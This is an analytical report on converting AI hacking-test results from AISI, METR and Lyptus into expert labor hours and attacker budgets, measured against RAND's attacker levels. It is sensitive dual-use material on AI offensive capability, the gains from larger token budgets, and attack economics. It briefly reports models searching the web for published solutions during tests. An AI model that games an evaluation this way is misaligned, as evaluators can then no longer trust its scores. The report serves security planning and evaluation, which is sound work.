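# Converting AI Hacking Performance into Expert Labor Hours and Attacker Budgets

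## What is being converted, and what are the five attacker levels?

Analysts use expert labor hours and attacker budgets to express how much hacking work an AI system can do. They start from a test in which an evaluator gives an AI model a set of hacking tasks, lets it attempt each task several times, and records the share of attempts that succeed. Security planners, by contrast, describe attackers by how many hackers they can put on a target, how skilled those hackers are, how long they can keep working and how much they can spend. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US nonprofit research organization RAND, uses similar factors to sort attack operations into five operational capacity (OC) levels, from OC1, an amateur working for a few days, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

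According to The Decoder's news report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 percent on the hardest tier of one suite of hacking tasks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2024 report's description of OC3, the level of a cybercrime syndicate, as ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to $1 million. The 71.4 percent score doesn't measure people, months or dollars, so it has to be converted before anyone can compare it with OC3. It also depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, and a harder set would have given a lower figure for the same model. Labor is the natural first step in the conversion, because evaluators already have estimates of how long a human expert would need for many of the tasks.

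### What the tests consist of

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes results from two kinds of hacking test. One is the narrow task, a self-contained test of one skill in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. The skills include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 narrow tasks, sorted into four tiers by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with ten years or more. The tiers measure the skill a task requires, not how many hours of labor it takes.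 An expert-tier task can be short, and the longest task in the suite AISI used for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes an expert 12 hours.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model attempts a multi-step intrusion. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's spring 2026 tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, so failed attempts still provide some information. The ranges omit much of what a real intruder faces. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, no defenders respond to it, and it is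 not penalized for setting off alerts.

Scores on both kinds of test depend on the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process; three words make about four tokens.) AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for a narrow task and up to 100 million for a run on a range. It keeps the cap on narrow tasks low so that results stay comparable across models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

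The token cap can have a large effect on the success rate. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI ran alongside the security firm Irregular. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which works out to a little over five points per doubling.

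A fixed token cap lowers success rates most on long tasks. AISI compared the time human experts need for a task with the tokens an AI agent uses on it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the agent used thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. A model capped at 2.5 million tokens can therefore fail a long task because it ran out of tokens, even if it has the skill to finish. A success rate without its token budget is a poor starting point for any conversion, especially for the long tasks that most resemble a real attacker's work.

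### Why developers want the comparison

AI developers hold assets that attackers want to steal, above all model weights, the learned numbers that contain a model's abilities. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defined five security levels alongside the five attacker levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker levels and defined matching security levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. The numbers match in both reports, so level 3 protection is meant to stop an OC3 operation. The assurance is weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

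RAND listed 38 attack methods and asked experts to rate each method's feasibility for each attacker level from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then assigned the defense against each method to the lowest security level where the method scored above 1 for the matching attackers, and adjusted these assignments in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a developer who wants protection only up to OC3 can leave out the defenses specific to those eight.

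RAND presents the scores as estimates of current feasibility, which might change substantially. If AI assistance lets a ten-person group use a method that used to require a state agency, the score for OC3 rises above 1, and the defense against that method belongs in SL3 rather than SL4. An existing SL3 system could then lack a defense that SL3 requires, even though its developer had changed nothing.

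Moving up a level to close such a gap is expensive. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put document classification, an insider-threat program and a ban on personal devices for AI research at level 3. Level 4 adds rooms shielded against radio leakage, strict rules on international travel and a limit on remote work to approved locations. Level 5 bans remote work on the insights and includes on-site living quarters. A developer will impose unnecessary restrictions if it overestimates the attackers and may lose the asset if it underestimates them.

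AI companies' safety policies tie security measures to the risk that a model presents, and RAND observes that they often define the required security by the attackers a model should withstand. For example, Google DeepMind's April 2026 policy sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which builds on RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack. RAND places insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups in OC3, so Security Level 2+ falls between SL2 and SL3.

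Researchers at RAND expect AI to strengthen weaker attackers in particular. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, counts less-resourced adversaries with growing help from AI models among the main threats to AI systems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. Planners still need to know how many levels this help raises an attacker, because even one level would change which defenses are adequate.

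### RAND's five definitions

The table below sets out the definitions in short form. The budget is in every case an upper limit.

| Level and title | People | Skill | Duration | Budget, up to | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None beforehand | None beforehand |
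| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure already in place | None beforehand |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure already in place | None beforehand for outside groups; significant for insiders |
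| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in varied professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, in similarly varied professions | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | Developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

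Every definition begins by describing operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a particular kind of team. The team is a standard for comparison, and an attacker does not have to employ one. Read literally, the definition of OC3 would include an operation run by one person with an AI system if it were as capable as that of ten experienced professionals with their money and infrastructure. Without this wording, comparing AI output to attacker levels would make little sense, since using AI does not add people to the attacker's staff.

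The formula also makes each row an upper limit. Three professionals working for a month provide more labor than OC2 and much less than OC3, so by labor they belong to OC3. RAND calls the categories thresholds along a continuum, and each category includes the capacities of all those below it. The titles are only examples of who might fall into a category, and the definition takes precedence if it conflicts with the title.

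Attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and RAND acknowledges that it simplifies these factors into a single scale. It did so because developers and policymakers need an ordered set of attackers to match AI capabilities to security requirements. A real operation may match different levels on different factors. A wealthy novice, for example, has OC3 money and OC1 skill. In such cases, RAND advises choosing the category that fits best and then adjusting the defenses where the actual threat differs.

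OC3 includes both outside groups of about ten professionals and insiders, such as a senior member of a research team, who have far less money and expertise but can already reach sensitive systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the defenses only partly overlap. An insider might copy a file in an afternoon, so hours of labor are not a meaningful measure for insiders, and any conversion of OC3 to labor can refer only to the outside groups.

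According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A hundred operations, each using 100 people for a year, would occupy 10,000 people and cost up to $1 billion. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and testimony by the FBI's director which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Both figures are well above these rough totals for OC4. A single OC5 operation could cost as much as a hundred OC4 operations.

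### Hours and hourly rates behind each level

RAND gives the number of people and the duration but not the hours. To calculate the hours, this report assumes that everyone works full time, with eight-hour days, 40-hour weeks and 160-hour months, or 1,920 hours a year. It takes "several" to mean three to five days at OC1, three to six weeks at OC2 and three to six months at OC3, and "years" at OC5 to mean two to five. At OC3, ten people working 160 hours a month would work 4,800 hours in three months or 9,600 in six. Dividing the $1 million budget by those hours gives about $208 an hour for the shorter operation and $104 for the longer one.

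All the hours, rates and ratios in this table are arithmetic on RAND's definitions. None of them is a RAND figure.

| Level | Reading of the duration | Labor in hours | Budget per hour | Labor, against the level below | Budget, against the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 to 5 days | 24 to 40 | $25 to $42 | – | – |
| OC2 | 3 to 6 weeks | 120 to 240 | $42 to $83 | 3 to 10 times | 10 times |
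| OC3 | 3 to 6 months | 4,800 to 9,600 | $104 to $208 | 20 to 80 times | 100 times |
| OC4 | 1 year | 192,000 | $52 | 20 to 40 times | 10 times |
| OC5 | 2 to 5 years | 3.84 to 9.6 million | $104 to $260 | 20 to 50 times | 100 times |

The ranges are wide because the wording is vague, and OC4 has a single value only because RAND specifies one year. The gaps between levels are still much larger than the uncertainty within them. The bottom of OC3 is 20 times the top of OC2, while the longest reading of "several months" is twice the shortest.

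The skill behind an hour of labor also varies by row. An OC1 hour comes from someone with limited expertise and an OC5 hour from someone years ahead of published knowledge, so forty hours of each would produce very different work. Because evaluators measure their tasks in expert hours, their figures match the labor at OC3 and above better than the labor at OC1.

Labor and budget grow at different rates across the levels. From OC3 to OC4, labor grows 20 to 40 times but the budget grows only 10 times, so the budget per hour of labor falls from between $104 and $208 to $52. At the other three steps, the budget grows at least as fast as labor. The drop at OC4 seems odd, because the OC4 team has more varied skills than the OC3 team and no obvious reason to be cheaper. It probably reflects round numbers, since RAND's budgets rise by factors of 10 and 100 and nothing suggests that RAND derived them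 from wages. Because the budget per hour differs between levels, converting AI performance into hours can place an operation at a different level than converting it into dollars.

RAND also does not state whether the budgets include salaries. Each definition refers to a total budget "on the specific operation". The word "total" suggests that pay is included, but "on the specific operation" could exclude it, since a hobbyist draws no wage and an intelligence agency pays its staff whether or not the operation goes ahead. Elsewhere in the report, RAND notes that states with existing capabilities pay much less for one more attack than the attack's full cost.

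At $100 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, labor alone would exceed RAND's budget for OC1 ($2,400 to $4,000 against $1,000), OC2 ($12,000 to $24,000 against $10,000) and OC4 ($19.2 million against $10 million). It would fit within the budget for OC3 ($480,000 to $960,000) and OC5 ($384 million to $960 million), though the upper estimates leave almost nothing for equipment. The whole OC4 operation costs at most $10 million if the budget includes pay, which would require wages well under $100 an hour, but it could cost $29.2 million if pay is separate. An analyst comparing the dollar value of AI work with OC4 has to choose between these two totals, which differ by a factor of almost three.

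## How does a test result become a number of expert hours?

Evaluators usually convert hacking results into hours by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software engineering, and other researchers have since applied it to hacking. A model with a three-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert three hours. The model might need ten minutes or a whole night, because the method doesn't count how long the AI works, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

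### The method step by step

The evaluator first gives every task an expert-hour label, the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR's current software suite has 228 tasks, and professional engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Because failed attempts are excluded, a hard task's label will be too short if the slower engineers give up on it.

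The model then attempts each task several times, usually under a fixed token budget, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Next, the evaluator fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, for each AI system. It can take this form:

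p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the expert time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. Doubling the task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−b). Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds as going from one hour to two, which is useful when a suite contains both thirty-second and ten-hour tasks.

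The last step is to find the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. At 80 percent the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore the length at which b(log2 h − log2 t) equals 1.386, and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, or 192 minutes, and a slope of 0.6, chosen for illustration. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 192 × 2^(−2.31), or about 39 minutes. The table shows the chance of success the same curve gives at other task lengths.

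| Expert time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 86% |
| 39 minutes | 80% |
| 1.6 hours | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% |
| 6.4 hours | 35% |
| 12.8 hours | 23% |
| 25.6 hours | 14% |

This model succeeds at about 50% of three-hour tasks and 80% of 39-minute tasks, so either length could correctly describe its ability. The gap between them depends on the slope, b. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be 73 minutes, and if b were 0.3, it would be 8 minutes. The better threshold depends on the attack. A criminal who can try the same exploit on hundreds of targets can tolerate a 50% failure rate, but an intruder whose first mistake will alert the defenders needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

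### How much the curve itself can mislead

METR originally fitted a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single slope for all models better predicted results on held-out tasks on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the choice of threshold changes the number of hours but not the ranking of models or the rate of growth.

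The logistic curve also assumes that every doubling of expert time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the curve's shape from METR's data, they found that difficulty barely changed between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that a model can move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their data come from software tasks, and the range where difficulty barely changes may be different for hacking tasks. Within that range, a small gain in success rate would look like a large gain in expert hours.

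The exact form of the curve may matter less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI performance on mathematical programming problems, compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the study treats its horizons only as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

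### Six minutes or three hours: the effect of the labels

In mid-2025, Peters (2025), a software engineer who paid for the tests personally, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks. The 552 tasks had expert times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering.

The labels may explain much of the gap. Forty of the tasks came from CyBench, a set of problems from international capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Peters labeled most of these with the time taken by the first team to solve the problem. He estimated the times for the other contest problems with AI assistance, using CyBench tasks as reference points, so the contest records influenced those labels too. A reader of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive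 Cybersecurity*, the version Peters posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that a record is the fastest time in a group, not the time a typical expert would need. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for the low horizon.

The curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so errors in the time labels carry over directly to the fitted horizon. If every label in a suite becomes ten times longer, so does the horizon, even though the model solves the same tasks. If typical experts needed ten times as long as the contest winners, Peters's six minutes would become an hour, which is about what METR found for software.

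Contest records are also a poor measure of labor because contestants usually compete in teams and may divide their time among several problems. The first correct answer to one CyBench problem came about 7.5 hours into the contest. That could represent 30 hours of labor if a team of four worked on nothing else, or 1.5 hours if only one member worked on it and started six hours in.

Even for a single expert working alone, the time depends on familiarity. Peters cites psychological research on speed tests, which found that people complete very short tasks faster the more often they have done them. Longer tasks probably show a similar effect, since a hacker who has attacked a particular kind of software before can skip much of the reading and many of the failed experiments that a newcomer would need. Both may be experts, so the same task could be labeled two hours or ten, depending on which of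 them the evaluator timed. For a comparison with RAND's attacker levels, the best label would be the time needed by someone like a member of the reference team, such as one of OC3's experienced professionals, who are probably slower than contest winners.

Other features of the 2025 tests affected the success rates but not the labels. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools only 15 or 25 times on the contest problems, which would lower its success rate. Many of the tasks had been public for years and had almost certainly been in the models' training data, which would raise it. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions, and then restricted their network access. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than OpenAI's larger o3, which Peters attributes mainly to chance.

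### The Lyptus study

In November 2025 Peters and a collaborator, Jack Payne, announced an extension of the work. Peters's *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) describes a plan to add tasks based on real vulnerabilities in real software, run each model three to five times per task, and pay a security professional for time estimates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, published the results in 2026 as *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. The study drew on seven benchmarks to produce a set of 291 tasks, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate the time estimates. Miller's conference talk on the project, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026), describes an accompanying study in which people attempted tasks of increasing length.

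Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. GLM-5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which corresponds to about half their horizon at the recent growth rate.

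The 32-fold increase between the two studies, from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours, probably overstates how much AI improved. The best models in the two studies came out roughly ten months apart, and with a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon should have grown only about 3.4 times over that period. The newest models were above the trend, which explains some of the difference. The rest, which could be as much as a factor of nine, probably comes from new tasks, better labels and more generous test conditions.

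The doubling times, however, are similar, at about five months in the 2025 tests and 5.7 months in the Lyptus study. We would expect this if the first set of labels was too short by a roughly constant factor, because that error would shorten every model's horizon in the same proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged. But comparing AI with an attacker level requires the actual number of hours, which depends most on the labels.

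The Lyptus horizons also apply only to tasks like those in the study, which are bounded problems with a checkable answer. *Model Evaluation*, a report on GPT-5.3-Codex by the security firm Irregular, found that the model performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the firm's multi-step scenarios. A three-hour horizon on single problems therefore doesn't show that a model could carry out a three-hour intrusion with many steps.

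### What a larger token budget does to the horizon

GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.1-hour horizon came from runs limited to two million tokens. With ten million, its horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the same 3.4-fold increase would take about ten months of AI progress.

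When the curve is shallow, a moderate change in success can produce such a large change in hours. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, moving the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours raises the chance of completing a 3.1-hour task from 50 to 74 percent. Modest errors in the success rate also become large errors in hours.

The 10.5-hour figure also needs caution because of how Lyptus apparently obtained it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the study, states that the larger budget applied only to tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had previously failed. Rerunning only the failures can raise the score but not lower it, even if the extra tokens are useless. If a model solves a task half the time, a second attempt after each failure raises its success rate to 75 percent, almost exactly matching the rise from 50 to 74 percent in the illustration.

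The real effect of a second attempt is probably smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this in one of their statistical models by treating repeated runs on a task as correlated. Part of the increase may still come from the retry rather than the budget. The longest task listed in the same web summary is 6.8 hours, so the 10.5 hours would also be an extrapolation beyond anything Lyptus tested.

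AISI's experiments with Irregular provide independent evidence that token budgets affect test results. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less from the additional tokens. A fixed low cap therefore lowers the newest models' results most and makes progress look slower than it would under a generous cap. AISI also mentions METR results suggesting that the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

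A horizon measured with a cap of two million tokens is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions. It is less suitable for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker can keep buying tokens past the evaluator's cap as long as the expected success is worth the cost.

### AISI's horizons and the end of the scale

AISI estimates horizons from its suite of narrow hacking tasks. It has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest. It usually reports the 80% horizon, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this figure holds only for tasks similar to those in its suite.

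Much of the gap between the 16-minute horizon and the three-hour Lyptus figures arises because the first uses an 80% success threshold and the second a 50% threshold. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 79 minutes. The remaining difference could come from the models, the tasks, the labels or the token cap, and separating these would require running the same models on both suites.

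AISI's estimates of the growth rate have also changed. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, and by February 2026 at 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. When AISI recalculated the second estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded the trend. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not yet tell whether they marked a faster rate of progress or an isolated jump.

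By then the models had reached the limit of the suite. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

The method can't produce a reliable horizon when a model completes the longest tasks every time, because the data don't show where its success starts to fall. Horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours then fit the data almost equally well. This is another reason AISI keeps its token cap low. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons at all. The measured horizons of the best models therefore depend partly on the cap.

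Six tasks are also too few to show that a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks in general. A model that could solve only 80 percent of all tasks of this length would still have a 26 percent chance of solving all six tasks in a random sample. These six tasks also have few human timings, so the time labels that matter most for the strongest models are the least certain in the suite.

METR's software suite has reached a similar limit. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom, so any labor or cost estimates calculated from it would also vary by more than a factor of six.

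Success rates can distinguish models without being converted to hours. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow tasks and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most capable hacking models released four months earlier. This comparison measures the lag in months and doesn't require labels for how long the tasks take.

### Hours on a cyber range

Cyber ranges could extend the scale, but AISI doesn't use its two ranges to calculate horizons, because two data points are too few to fit a curve. It does give an expert time for its corporate range, "The Last Ones", so readers can express a run on it in hours.

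Models have improved quickly on this range. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 9.8. Allowing 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator.

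AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview's average includes its three complete runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

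Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent (exact 95 percent confidence interval). Six in ten, the later result of the newer Mythos Preview version, is compatible with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. The ranges overlap widely, so these counts alone don't establish that the newer version is better. GPT-5.5's published results have also varied. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, cites an AISI evaluation of 30 April with two completions in ten attempts, while AISI's May post gave three.

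AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the research paper completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't finish the range either, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

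The expert time for "The Last Ones" is uncertain. AISI gives 14 hours in its research paper and 20 hours in its April post, both for a 32-step attack, and does not explain the difference in the post. Using the higher figure increases the converted value of the same complete run by 43 percent.

Because the range starts from a foothold and has no defenders, both labels also cover only part of the labor in a real intrusion. An expert who had to break in first and then stay hidden would need more time. (AISI plans to add ranges with active defenses.)

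### Partial credit

Most runs on a range end partway through, so an analyst has to decide how many expert hours to count for an unfinished attack. The best single run in AISI's research paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent). According to AISI, those steps correspond to roughly 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the full attack (43 percent). The share of hours is lower because the early steps are shorter. An expert would need about 16 minutes on average for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

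The table shows how many expert hours this one run earns under different rules. The figures are arithmetic on AISI's numbers.

| Rule for giving credit | Hours, if the attack takes 14 | Hours, if the attack takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for a complete attack | 0 | 0 |
| Equal credit for every step | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Credit for the expert time of each completed step | about 6 | about 6 to 12 |

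The last entry is a range because AISI hasn't published which steps account for the six additional hours. The run still counts as 6 hours if all of the additional hours belong to the ten steps the model didn't reach, and as 12 if they all belong to the steps it completed.

Each rule suits a different purpose. An attacker who wants to take over the network gains little from a run that stops at step 22, so a planner worried about autonomous attacks should count only complete runs. A human hacker who uses the model as an assistant could continue from step 23 and would still save the time needed for the first 22 steps, so credit by expert time is the better measure in that case. Equal credit for every step is the easiest to calculate, but it gives a 16-minute step the same value as a 48-minute one. On this range, it overstates the labor that an unfinished run replaces.

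The rule for giving credit also changes the apparent gap between models. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. If every step gets equal credit, Mythos Preview is credited with 38 percent more hours than Opus 4.6. If only complete attacks get credit, Mythos Preview averages 6 hours per attempt (three tenths of 20) and Opus 4.6 gets none.

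Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends its scoring method from individual tasks to whole attack scenarios. The firm observes that experts may need weeks or months for a complete operation, far more than the 20 hours for AISI's corporate range.

### A horizon is not a total

A time horizon and a total of credited hours are both measured in hours, but the horizon is the length of a single task. To get the total, the analyst multiplies the length of each task by the model's success rate on it and adds up the results.

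An expert would need 112 hours to complete a suite of forty 24-minute tasks, twenty 1.6-hour tasks and ten 6.4-hour tasks. A model with the curve from the earlier example, which has a horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.6, would earn the following credit.

| Tasks | Expert hours in total | Success rate | Hours credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks of 24 minutes | 16 | 86% | 13.7 |
| 20 tasks of 1.6 hours | 32 | 65% | 20.7 |
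| 10 tasks of 6.4 hours | 64 | 35% | 22.7 |
| All 70 tasks | 112 | – | 57.1 |

The model earns 57 hours of credit, although it would fail most of the 6.4-hour tasks. If the evaluator added another 70 tasks with the same lengths and difficulty, the total would double to 114 hours while the horizon stayed at 3.2 hours. The total therefore depends on how much work the test contains, so it is a poor measure of ability unless the suite represents a specific body of work, such as all the tasks in a planned attack.

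Long tasks dominate the total, even when the model usually fails them. On the example curve, the model gets an average of 1.6 hours of credit for a 3.2-hour task. It gets 3.6 hours for a 25.6-hour task, more than twice as much, despite a success rate of only 14 percent. With a slope below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), expected credit keeps growing with task length, because the length increases faster than the success rate falls. An evaluator could then raise the average credit per task just by choosing longer tasks.

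In AISI's narrow suite, a model's total credit can depend heavily on the expert-time labels of a few tasks. Of the six longest tasks, one would take an expert 12 hours and the other five at least eight hours each, for a total of at least 52 hours. Mythos Preview completes all six every time, so it would earn at least 52 hours of credit for them, as much as for 195 tasks of 16 minutes each. If the true expert times for those six were half as long, the model would lose at least 26 hours of credit, even with the same test results.

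## How do expert hours become dollars?

An analyst converts expert hours to dollars by multiplying them by an hourly rate. The result is the replacement value, which is what it would cost to hire people for the work the model did. Running cost is a separate figure for what the attacker pays to have the model do that work, including failed attempts and human checking. At $60 an hour, a 20-hour task has a replacement value of $1,200, whether the attacker spent $5 or $5,000 on tokens.

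Replacement value, which is what an expert would charge for the same work, is the figure to compare with an attacker's payroll. Running cost shows whether an attacker can afford the model and when hiring a person would be cheaper. Confusing the two produces large errors. If a model does $1,200 of expert work for $267, the attacker saves $933, not $1,200, and saves nothing if it would never have hired the expert.

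### The cost of one success

Let c be the cost of one attempt, r the cost of having a person check the result, and p the success rate. If every attempt has the same chance of success and past failures don't affect it, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. Each attempt costs c + r, which gives:

running cost per success = (c + r) / p

Irregular has proposed a version without the checking term. AISI explains that this version divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

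AISI estimates that its corporate range would take an expert 20 hours, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. If, for illustration, an attempt costs $100 and someone paid $60 an hour spends an hour checking it, the running cost per success is (100 + 60) / 0.6, or about $267. Without the checking, it is about $167. At $60 an hour, the expert's 20 hours have a replacement value of $1,200, which is 4.5 times the running cost with checking and 7.2 times the cost without it.

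The success rate is the least certain input. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent, which puts the running cost between $182 and $615. Hiring the expert is cheaper only if the success rate falls below about 13 percent.

The $267 is also an average. The attacker pays $160 if the first attempt works, but about 6 percent of the time the first three attempts fail and the attacker pays at least $640.

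The formula gives a misleading cost when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50 percent, and the formula gives $320 per success. But each success on the first task costs $160, and the model can't solve the second at any budget. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so an analyst should calculate the cost for each task separately when there are enough attempts.

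Setup and supervision add two more terms:

running cost per success = F/n + (c + s + r) / p

F is the one-off cost of setting up the system, n is the number of successes over which the attacker spreads it, and s is the cost of supervising one attempt. An operator who spends 40 hours at $60 building the tools has a setup cost of $2,400. For a single success, the model is then far more expensive than the expert. The attacker breaks even at the third success, and over a hundred successes the setup adds $24 to the cost of each. The cost of supervising each attempt doesn't fall with repeated use. If someone watches each attempt for two hours, the running cost rises from $267 to $467.

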